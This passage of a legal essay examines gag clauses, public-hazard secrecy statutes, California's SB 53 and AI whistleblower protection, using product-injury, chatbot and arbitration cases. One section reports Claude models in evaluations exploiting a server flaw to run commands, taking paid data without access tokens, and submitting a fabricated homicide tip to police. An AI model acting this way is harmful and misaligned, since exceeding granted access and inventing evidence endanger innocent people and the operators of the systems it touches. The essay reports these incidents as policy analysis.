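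It is harder to show that secrecy caused a particular death. Nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a family hunting trip in Montana when a Remington 700 rifle misfired. Twelve years earlier, in a neighbouring town, the same model had misfired and shot 14-year-old Brent Aleksich in both legs. According to Stanford Law School, the Barbers did not know about that shooting because a federal court had sealed the record for years. They might well have chosen another rifle if they had known.

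Levine and Girion report that from the early 1980s one judge after another sealed evidence about the rifle's trigger. In 2014 a judge in Missouri refused to do so, and the documents showed that Remington had known of the defect since the late 1940s. The company recalled the rifles. By then people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths.

They describe a similar case involving OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001, and the judge let the company file evidence about its marketing under seal. The case settled before trial. More than a dozen other judges allowed the same secrecy over the next few years, while sales and deaths rose. The West Virginia judge released the sealed documents only after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on some of them in 2016.

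Reuters concluded that allegedly defective products killed or seriously injured hundreds of thousands of people after judges in a handful of cases allowed such sealing. Some of these people would have been hurt even without the sealing, because doctors might have kept prescribing the drug and hunters might have ignored the news. No study has estimated how many injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented, and Levine and Girion acknowledge that secrecy makes a complete analysis impossible. Still, Miller's defenders can't reasonably demand exact numbers when the evidence needed to calculate them is sealed. The rifle is the most persuasive case, since the danger was simple, owners could easily avoid it, and the company acted once the documents came out.

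Punishing someone for disclosure can also deter later disclosures. David Egilman, a professor at Brown University and an expert witness in a case about the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave confidential records from its maker, Eli Lilly, to *The New York Times*. Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and in 2007 Egilman paid the company $100,000. About a year later Lilly pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.4 billion over illegal marketing of the drug. When Egilman later saw Purdue's records as an expert in opioid litigation, he did not leak them. He asked a Massachusetts judge to allow their release, then dropped the request when the judge seemed sceptical. "I could have stopped this," he told Reuters. He was probably judging himself too harshly, but his experience plausibly shows how a penalty affects people who are inclined to speak out.

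On balance, the evidence supports requiring judges to examine secrecy about physical dangers before approving it. Nobody has compared categorical bans like Florida's with balancing laws like Washington's, so it is not yet known whether the bans prevent more injuries.

Miller's arguments are also much weaker for a gag clause that an employee signs when she is hired. He wanted to protect people whom a court had forced to hand over private papers, but her employer chose to show her its test results. There is also no lawsuit to settle when she signs, so refusing to enforce her promise can't discourage a settlement.

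## Whether a dangerous AI system counts as a public hazard

An AI researcher in Florida who breaks a gag clause can avoid the balancing test if she shows that the clause conceals a public hazard. She has to prove that the danger comes from an "instrumentality", has already caused injury and is likely to cause more. After *Stivers*, it must also threaten public health or safety, not just people's finances.

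### Models, apps and skipped tests

An AI model should qualify as an instrumentality. The list of examples in the Florida House of Representatives' *Sunshine in Litigation Act* begins "including but not limited to", so leaving out software doesn't exclude it. The court in *Stivers* understood an instrumentality as a means of doing something, and people use models to do many things.

A developer may reply that a model only produces words, which courts generally don't treat as products. A federal judge considered this argument after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) held that the app was a product for her claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from the ideas or expressions within it. Among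 the design defects, she alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters to use human mannerisms. The judge relied partly on a Florida trial court's 2022 decision that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

The order is fairly weak authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, other courts disagree about whether online platforms are products, and Florida's own courts need not follow a federal judge's view of Florida law. But the researcher has less to prove than Garcia did, because a product is only one example of an instrumentality. A surgical technique, for instance, can be a public hazard without being a product. A court could therefore agree with a developer that its AI system is not a product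 under product liability law and still find that the system is a public hazard.

The Act also covers the "condition" of a product, which suits AI well because the same model may refuse dangerous requests with a filter on and answer them with it off. The researcher could therefore describe the hazard as the model without its filter.

A skipped safety test is harder to fit into the definition. A developer's process for releasing models is a procedure, but leaving out a test injures people only if the model then does. If a released model has hurt people, the researcher should argue that the skipped test is information concerning that hazard, which a contract also may not conceal. If the model has hurt nobody, the omission probably isn't a hazard. The argument that the release process is itself a hazard would be stronger if the developer had released several untested models and several of them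 had injured people, because the process would then resemble a surgical technique with a bad record.

### Dangers that have not hurt anyone

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Nobody has used the model to build one. The model is not a public hazard on a literal reading of "has caused and is likely to cause injury", because it has not caused any injury.

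The chemist could describe her hazard more broadly because diethylene glycol is the same poison in every bottle of contaminated cough syrup. That approach works less well for the researcher, because two AI models can behave very differently even if the same company built them, so an injury involving one is weak evidence about the other. Past deaths from the disease wouldn't help her much either, because the fact her contract conceals is that a model will help someone spread it.

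She might also ask the judge to read "and" as "or", though this would be unlikely to succeed. Courts occasionally do this when the literal meaning would defeat a statute's purpose, but the *Stivers* court looked past the literal text to narrow the Act, and this reading would broaden it. A broader reading would also strengthen the complaint that manufacturers cannot tell what the Act covers.

The word "likely" creates a separate problem. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, few people would call the attack likely, but the expected toll is 20,000 deaths, far more than from almost any defective tyre. The definition works badly for such rare disasters, which are what many AI safety researchers worry about most, though it works well for products that injure people regularly.

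### A chatbot and a car

The researcher has a much stronger case if people have already been hurt. According to Garcia's complaint, her son began using Character.AI in April 2023, became more withdrawn, and died in February 2024, about an hour after his last exchange with one of its characters. The company could argue that other things in his life caused his death. The judge found Garcia's allegations sufficient, reasoning that the companies had created a foreseeable risk they could control. But no jury decided what caused the death, so an employee who relied on the case in a dispute over a gag clause would have to prove causation herself.

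In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Associated Press (2026) reported that none of the court documents disclosed the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the settlement was still pending in February, when an Orlando law firm seeking a share of the fees said the parties had not kept it informed.

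None of this shows that the settlement contains a gag clause. The parties may only have kept the amount private, as parties often do. News coverage doesn't mention anyone invoking the Sunshine in Litigation Act, though a motion could have gone unreported. If Garcia did promise not to discuss the app's dangers, and Florida law governs the agreement, she would have a good argument that subsection (4) voids the promise. Her case was in federal court, but that would matter less than it would for a protective order, because subsection (4) limits what the parties can agree to, not what a judge can seal.

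The company's best answer would probably be that the app is no longer likely to cause injury, because in October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user overnight. A tyre maker can't make this argument so easily, since its old tyres stay on the road until somebody replaces them. A developer that lets people download its model can't make it at all, because they can keep running the old version. A judge should still want evidence that the company's change worked. An employee who knows that children easily get past the age check has the kind of information the Act protects.

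Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI may be a larger test. The state sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice about self-harm and violence had led to several deaths in Florida, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state also blames ChatGPT for cognitive decline and behavioural addiction among teenagers. Under *Stivers*, the deaths clearly qualify as injuries. Addiction probably does too, because it affects health, but cognitive decline would be harder to prove.

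Florida asked a state circuit court to find that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT is a public nuisance, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains. Such a finding would help an employee who wanted to show that ChatGPT is a public hazard, but it wouldn't settle the question, because nuisance law has its own test. More immediately, if OpenAI asks the court to seal its internal safety records, the judge will first have to decide whether the records concern a public hazard.

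*Benavides v. Tesla* is a simpler example because a car is clearly a product. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible and the driver two thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

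The verdict helps an employee because it shows that a product can cause an injury even when its user was mostly to blame, and the Act doesn't require the product to be the only cause. The case also showed how important a company's information can be. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer. An engineer who knew of a repeated fault in a system still on the road would have about as strong a claim under the Act as any AI worker could. But Tesla changes its software often, and under *Hall-Edwards* a judge should not extend a finding about one version to others without evidence.

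### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described incidents in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Others reached data without the required access token or fee.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.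 The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

These incidents are not public hazards under Florida's definition, because they injured nobody. Getting paid data without paying is the sort of financial harm that *Stivers* excludes. The false murder tip is more troubling because it could have sent detectives after an innocent person, although it didn't.

The police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July, and most of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed it on 28 September. The police heard about it on 7 or 8 October, so a gag clause could have concealed it for only about ten days. An engineer who called the police in that time would have had little help from the Act but a strong defence at common law, because she would have been warning investigators about false evidence in their own case.

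The example shows a weakness in any law that applies only after an injury. An incident that does no harm often gives warning of a danger before anyone is hurt, but an employee who reports one has to rely on some other source of public policy.

### What California's AI law protects

Under section 179 of the Restatement, judges can find public policy in legislation. The most relevant legislation is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to certain people.

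A covered employee is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the transparency part of SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

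A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
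- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer could therefore argue that a model that repeats a textbook on anthrax poses no catastrophic risk.

California's law thus covers roughly what Florida's leaves out. It requires no past injury, but the possible harm must be enormous.

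| What the employee reveals | Public hazard in Florida? | Catastrophic risk in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon in an internal test | No, because nobody has been injured | Yes, if an attack that hurts more than 50 people is a foreseeable and material risk |
| A chatbot's design contributes to suicides | Probably, if she proves causation and a continuing danger | No, because the deaths occur separately and in none of the listed ways |
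| A driver-assistance system has a fault linked to deaths | Very probably, for versions still in use | No, because a crash rarely hurts more than 50 people |
| A model sent a false tip to the police | No, because it caused no physical injury | No, on the known facts |

The law forbids an employer to enforce a contract that would prevent a covered employee from reporting the failed weapons test to the attorney general. This answers the first question under section 178, so a judge doesn't need to weigh competing interests.

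A skipped safety test may also be easier to report in California. A large frontier developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue) has to publish its procedures for managing catastrophic risk and comply with them, so it breaks the law if it skips a test it promised there. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee, even one not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections, can then report the violation to the government under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That statute could also protect someone who reported a model's intrusion into a server, if she reasonably believed the intrusion broke computer crime law.

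But Section 1107.1 has large gaps. It's unclear whether "covered employee" means most people who work on security and safety or only a few specialists. The term excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, so an employee elsewhere might not have been protected even if her company's models were just as capable. That list may well have grown since. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter to people doing classified work.

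Even when an employee's report is protected, the officials who receive it may have little power to act on it. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### Two readings of a narrow law

Section 1107.1 doesn't apply if the report concerns a risk of 40 deaths, comes from a contractor, or goes to a newspaper. A judge then has to decide what the section implies about such reports.

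The developer will argue that the limits are deliberate. Legislators set a minimum number of deaths, specified which employees are covered, and wrote a short list of recipients to which they could have added journalists. They also exempted employees' reports from California's public records law because such reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" if the public saw them. On this view, the legislature decided that information about catastrophic risks should go only to officials, and a judge who protected a leak to the press would undo that decision.

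The employee will answer that the legislature set a minimum. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally and provides that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The public-policy defence was part of existing law in 2025, so the statute is a poor basis for removing it. The legislature also found that whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" are key instruments for increasing transparency. Even when deciding only whether to grant a temporary order against a developer, a judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

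The employee seems right about reports to officials. Legislators who wanted to hear about a risk of 51 deaths probably did not want to let companies punish someone for reporting a risk of 49. They may have set a high threshold to spare companies new duties and lawsuits, but that is no reason to enforce a contract against someone who tells the attorney general about a smaller danger. The same reasoning applies to a contractor who reports something a covered employee could report.

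The developer's argument against publishing everything is the stronger one. The exemption from public records law shows that legislators were concerned about public access to these reports, and a judge shouldn't ignore it just because another part of the statute promotes transparency.

But SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model, and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If a developer publishes a summary implying that its model passed a weapons test, and an employee tells a newspaper that it failed, she reveals something the public should already have known. A judge could therefore refuse to enforce a gag clause against her without inventing a new policy.

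This argument depends on the model having been released. If a developer uses a model only internally, it sends confidential summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services roughly every three months. An employee who tells a newspaper about a dangerous internal model therefore can't say that the law already required publication. She can still argue that the danger is serious and that officials haven't acted, but she would be relying more on the judge's own view of the public welfare.

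The California Legislature can only declare California's policy. A judge applying another state's law may find SB 53 persuasive, especially if that state has no AI law, but she doesn't have to follow it.

### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no equivalent of California's section 1107.1, but that is weak evidence of legislators' views on gag clauses, because New York already had a broader general whistleblower law.

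Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. They don't have to allege a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the section covers significant harm to even one person. A New York judge could therefore find a public policy in favour of reporting a dangerous chatbot without deciding whether it might kill 50 people. Section 740 forbids retaliation but doesn't mention gag clauses, so the judge would still have to weigh secrecy against disclosure. The RAISE Act would strengthen the case for disclosure by showing that the state wants to know about AI incidents in particular.

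In May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and workers could not sign away their rights. It would protect reports made within the company or to federal officials or Congress, but not to the press.

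Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and a judge can't treat it as public policy merely because senators from both parties support it. Its failure to pass so far should not help a developer's case much either, because Congress leaves most bills unpassed for reasons that have little to do with their merits. If passed, the bill would fill the most obvious gaps in California's law, because it would apply in every state, regardless of how much computing power a company used.

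### When secrecy protects the public

So far, confidentiality has mostly served the company's own interests, but secrecy about dangerous AI capabilities can also protect the public. A test report may contain the prompts that made a model explain how to culture a pathogen, along with the explanation. Someone could use the full report to kill people, whereas hospitals that learned about the contaminated syrup could only use that information to protect patients.

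Recent work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, shows how a developer can warn the public without publishing its methods. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected and urged everyone to move to them quickly. But they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

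A bank can learn from this statement that it should replace its older cryptography soon, while an attacker learns that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it. If an employee had disclosed only the same facts, a court would have had little reason to punish her once the companies had announced them. If she had published the methods, almost any judge would rightly have enforced her promise of secrecy. The special public interest in enforcement counts for little in most cases under section 178, but it would probably decide that one.

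Anthropic doesn't keep every such method secret. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system then in use. The company's choices suggest that a judge could sensibly ask whether the withheld detail would let someone cause harm before others could prevent it.

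SB 53 draws a similar line between withholding sensitive details and concealing that they exist. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Describing a danger sometimes also tells people how to exploit it. Even knowing that something is possible can help an attacker, who then knows the search is worth the effort. An employee who names the pathogen in a failed test may tell a terrorist where to start. Readers can understand the danger without the pathogen's name, so she can usually avoid this by saying only that the model gave working help with a biological weapon and that the managers knew and released it anyway.

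Outsiders can't check a vague warning, though, so a newspaper may be reluctant to print it, and the company can dismiss it as the complaint of a disgruntled employee. The best solution is often to give the details in confidence to officials who can assess them and to tell the public only the general facts. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge can read the full report in camera.

A judge should also be more willing to enforce a promise of silence that lasts while somebody is fixing the problem than one that lasts forever and leaves everyone exposed. The cryptography statement supported temporary secrecy while people replace the vulnerable systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.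 If that is right, secrecy gives defenders some time but can't protect them indefinitely.

She should also be wary of letting the company alone decide what is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in its October report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was probably reasonable, and Anthropic had notified the government agencies involved. But a company can give the same reasons for hiding an embarrassing failure. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the October disclosures but thought they showed the need for independent verification.

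A developer that argues for secrecy on public safety grounds should have to show the judge which passages would help an attacker, and how. If it can, the judge should keep those passages secret even if the managers behaved badly, because the people at risk from publication did nothing wrong. If the developer can show only that the information would frighten customers or lead regulators to ask questions, that is a reason to release it.

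## Which forum decides, and what a refusal is worth

Unless a dispute reaches a court, no judge can separate the parts of a safety report that would help an attacker from those that would merely embarrass the company. Employers try to control who decides a dispute, and under which law, through the contract. A choice-of-law clause names the state whose law governs, a forum clause names the place where the parties must sue, and an arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker whose rulings courts rarely disturb. An employee may win in one forum and lose on the same facts in another.

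### Which state's law applies

Most American courts follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* or a similar rule. They normally apply the law that the contract names, with two exceptions. The first is when the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and there was no other reasonable basis for choosing its law. The second is when applying that law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have governed if the contract had named none.

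Suppose an engineer lives and works in San Francisco for an AI developer incorporated in Delaware, and her contract contains a gag clause and chooses Delaware law. The developer's incorporation is enough of a connection to Delaware to support that choice, so she has to show that enforcing the gag clause would violate a fundamental policy of California. If she is a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, she can cite section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. If she went to a newspaper instead, she must first persuade the judge that California has any policy on the subject.

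California also gives its workers a simpler route. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employee who mainly lives and works in the state can void a term that her employer required as a condition of the job if it sends her disputes to another state or deprives her of California's legal protection. The section applies to contracts made or changed since 2017. It doesn't help an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the term, so it may exclude some highly paid researchers.

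This engineer probably can't use Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, even if her employer's chatbot has hurt people in Florida. Those injuries give Florida an interest in the secret, but the test under section 187 is which state is most closely connected with the contract, and that is California. The answer changes if her contract names Florida law, as it might if the developer is based in Miami. A choice of state law normally includes the state's statutes, and here that would include the Act's subsection voiding contract terms that conceal a public hazard. A California judge would have little reason to object, since the Act protects the engineer more than California's common law does.

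A Florida newspaper or an injured user could try suing the developer in Florida for a declaration that the engineer's gag clause is void. The judge would first have to decide whether a Florida statute governs a contract that two parties signed and performed in California. Florida's Supreme Court usually respects the parties' choice of law. In *Mazzoni Farms v DuPont* (2000), it applied a Delaware-law clause to growers who had settled claims over the fungicide Benlate, although they said DuPont had obtained the settlements by fraud. Florida courts reject the chosen law only if it conflicts with a strong public policy. The Act's declaration that such terms are "contrary to public policy" is good evidence of one, but no reported decision appears to have applied it to an employment contract from another state.

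### Florida's Act in federal court

A gag-clause dispute can go to federal court if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, or if the company adds a claim under the federal trade secrets statute. Since *Erie Railroad v Tompkins* (1938), federal judges have applied state substantive law and federal procedural law to state claims. According to the Florida Senate's review, substantive laws create rights or impose duties, and procedural laws enforce them.

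In *Ronque v Ford Motor Co* (1992), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida declined to apply the Act, calling it "a procedural rule inapplicable in this federal proceeding" in a passage the review quotes. That description covered the whole section, including subsection (4), which voids contract terms, so a developer will cite it against any employee who relies on that subsection.

The reasoning works well for the subsections about court orders. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already governs when a federal judge may issue a protective order, and a state can't replace it. But no federal rule determines whether a promise of silence is valid. Subsection (4) changes what the parties owe each other, so it is substantive by the review's own definition.

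The opposite view would also let a company enforce a clause against an employee that is void in a Miami state court, simply by choosing the federal court nearby. The Supreme Court decided *Erie* partly to discourage such forum shopping. *Ronque* is one trial judge's decision and binds no other judge, and extending it to subsection (4) would be a mistake.

Even so, federal court would be worse for the employee in one respect, because even if she won on the contract, the judge could use Rule 26(c) to bar her from publishing company records she obtained during the case, without first deciding whether the records concern a public hazard.

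### The engineer General Motors silenced

Ronald Elwell worked for General Motors (GM) from 1959 to 1989. He spent fifteen of those years in a group that studied how GM's vehicles performed, especially those involved in lawsuits. He specialised in vehicle fires and helped GM's lawyers defend the company. His relationship with GM began to sour in 1987. In May 1991, lawyers in a Georgia case questioned him under oath about a GM pickup truck that had caught fire after a collision. He testified that the truck's fuel system was inferior to competing products, although he had defended the same system several times as GM's witness.

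A month later Elwell sued GM in Michigan for wrongful discharge, and GM countersued, accusing him of disclosing confidential information and taking documents. They settled in August 1992. GM paid him an undisclosed sum, and at both sides' request the Michigan court issued a permanent injunction. It barred him from testifying in any lawsuit involving GM without the company's written consent, except for the Georgia case. Under a separate agreement, GM could not take action against him if another court ordered him to testify.

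Beverly Garner died in Missouri in February 1990, when the Chevrolet Blazer she was riding in crashed and its engine caught fire. Her sons, Kenneth and Steven Baker, blamed a faulty fuel pump and subpoenaed Elwell. GM objected that the Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect each other's judgments, made the Michigan injunction binding in Missouri. The federal trial judge let Elwell testify, and the jury awarded the sons $11.3 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict because of the injunction.

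In *Baker v General Motors* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. Justice Ginsburg explained that Michigan could settle what Elwell and GM owed each other. But the Bakers had taken no part in the Michigan case, and a Michigan judge could not decide which witnesses a Missouri court could hear. The injunction could still stop Elwell from volunteering his testimony.

This is useful to people injured by a product. If a developer and a former researcher agree to an injunction in California, a family suing in Texas over a chatbot can still subpoena the researcher. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to call a newspaper, because a reporter can't compel her to talk.

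The decision also limits the public-policy defence. The Missouri trial judge had relied partly on Missouri's policy in favour of full disclosure, and Ginsburg rejected that reason. A court may refuse on public-policy grounds to apply another state's *law*, but she found no "roving" exception that lets it refuse to honour another state's *judgment*. The Court had applied the same principle in *Fauntleroy v Lum* (1908), when it made Mississippi enforce a Missouri judgment based on a gambling contract that was illegal in Mississippi. An employee who agrees to an injunction enforcing her former employer's gag clause therefore gives up much of her defence in every state.

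### Meta's emergency award

An arbitrator can apply the public-policy defence just as a judge can, but an employee who relies on it usually can't choose which of them decides. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v Cardegna* (2006), Florida borrowers argued that their loan contracts were illegal because they charged criminal rates of interest. The Supreme Court sent that question to an arbitrator because the borrowers had challenged the whole contract, not the arbitration clause itself. An argument that a gag clause violates public policy will usually go to an arbitrator too.

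Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in August 2017. She then signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause and a promise to make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that she signed under duress, because Meta would not let her claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses or keep health cover for herself and her two children unless she signed.

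On 7 March 2025, Meta requested emergency arbitration against Wynn-Williams, who was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta executives of sexual harassment and describes the company's efforts to enter China. The arbitrator held a hearing without her on 11 March, the day the book came out, and ruled the next day. Her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) alleges that Meta sent notice of the hearing only to an email address it knew she had not used for years.

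Her publisher, Macmillan, did attend and argued that it was not bound by an agreement it had never signed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). The arbitrator accepted that he had no power over Macmillan, whose book became a bestseller. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, stop disparaging Meta and retract her earlier disparaging comments.

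The arbitrator was enforcing a nondisparagement clause, which can forbid true statements too, and at that stage he only had to find that Meta was likely to win. Meta never brought a defamation claim. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Fortune (2025), therefore overstated the ruling by saying it affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published".

On 31 March the arbitrator refused to lift the order and suggested that Wynn-Williams could not even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified to a Senate subcommittee nine days later anyway. The American Arbitration Association appointed a second arbitrator to decide the whole case, and in April 2026 he told her that she would violate the order by voluntarily appearing at an event if she knew or should know that her book would be on sale there and that her presence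 would probably encourage sales. When her lawyer asked how this applied to the Hay Festival in Wales, the arbitrator declined to say.

She went to the festival and sat on stage without speaking. According to her motion, Meta then asked for further sanctions, citing reports that the publicity had increased sales.

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California. Meta replied that she was using the lawsuit to sell books and that an arbitrator had already ruled against her, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*. A judge heard argument in August, and the second arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. When the book came out, experts had told KQED that many federal and state laws protected it. They were right about the book but too optimistic about Wynn-Williams, who in late November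 was still bound by the interim order after more than twenty months, though nobody had tested it at a full hearing.

Her best way to avoid arbitration is probably a 2022 federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act. It lets a person alleging harassment reject an arbitration clause she signed before the dispute arose, and a court decides whether the Act applies. Meta could argue that it doesn't, either because the harassment dispute arose before the severance agreement or because Meta's own claim is about a book. A researcher who reveals a failed weapons test has no comparable law to cite.

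Another of Wynn-Williams's arguments matters more to AI employees. Meta told shareholders in 2022 that it does not enforce nondisparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct. She contends that she relied on this statement and that Meta can't now go back on it. Google has similarly assured former DeepMind staff that it does not enforce its lifetime ban on criticism. If Wynn-Williams loses on this point, former DeepMind staff will have little reason to trust that assurance.

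Her lawyers also cite a July 2024 decision in a National Labor Relations Board case, which struck down a narrower nondisparagement term in another Meta separation agreement. That decision did not stop the arbitrator from ruling against her eight months later. Federal labour law excludes supervisors from its protections, which is probably why she stresses in her complaint that she needed approval to hire people or spend money.

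Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. She said she couldn't discuss her own case and spoke partly about AI. The *Guardian*'s report, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), quotes her argument that parliaments, the press and the law are outside the building, while the "people who know are on the inside." She complained that the industry buys silence by contract and "the courts enforce the contract", though in her own case an arbitrator did so.

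The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just proposed letting victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely despite a nondisclosure agreement. Wynn-Williams welcomed this but wanted it to cover existing agreements too. As Burnham described it, the proposal would not help an engineer who has agreed to keep secret that a model is dangerous.

### How courts review an award

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court must confirm a final award unless it finds a serious defect, such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers. An ordinary legal mistake isn't enough. Wynn-Williams argues that the emergency arbitrator exceeded his powers because the arbitration rules allow only remedies that a court could grant, and no court could constitutionally have banned her speech so broadly. Meta can reply that she agreed to be silent and that courts sometimes order people to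 keep such promises.

Courts have also refused to enforce arbitration awards that violate public policy, but the Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. In *United Paperworkers v Misco* (1987), a company fired Isiah Cooper, who operated a machine with dangerous blades, after police found him in a car in its car park with a lit marijuana cigarette in the ashtray. An arbitrator reinstated him. Lower courts overturned the award because they thought it violated a policy against operating dangerous machinery under the influence of drugs. The Supreme Court restored the award, holding that a court must find an explicit policy in laws and precedents, and can't redo the arbitrator's fact-finding to show that an award violates that policy.

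*Eastern Associated Coal v Mine Workers* (2000) concerned James Smith, who drove heavy vehicles on public roads and twice tested positive for marijuana. The arbitrator gave him his job back after a three-month unpaid suspension, on condition that he accept treatment and random testing. The Court upheld this award too. It said the issue was whether the order to reinstate him violated public policy, not whether his drug use did. Seven justices accepted that an award might violate public policy without breaking a specific law, but they gave no example.

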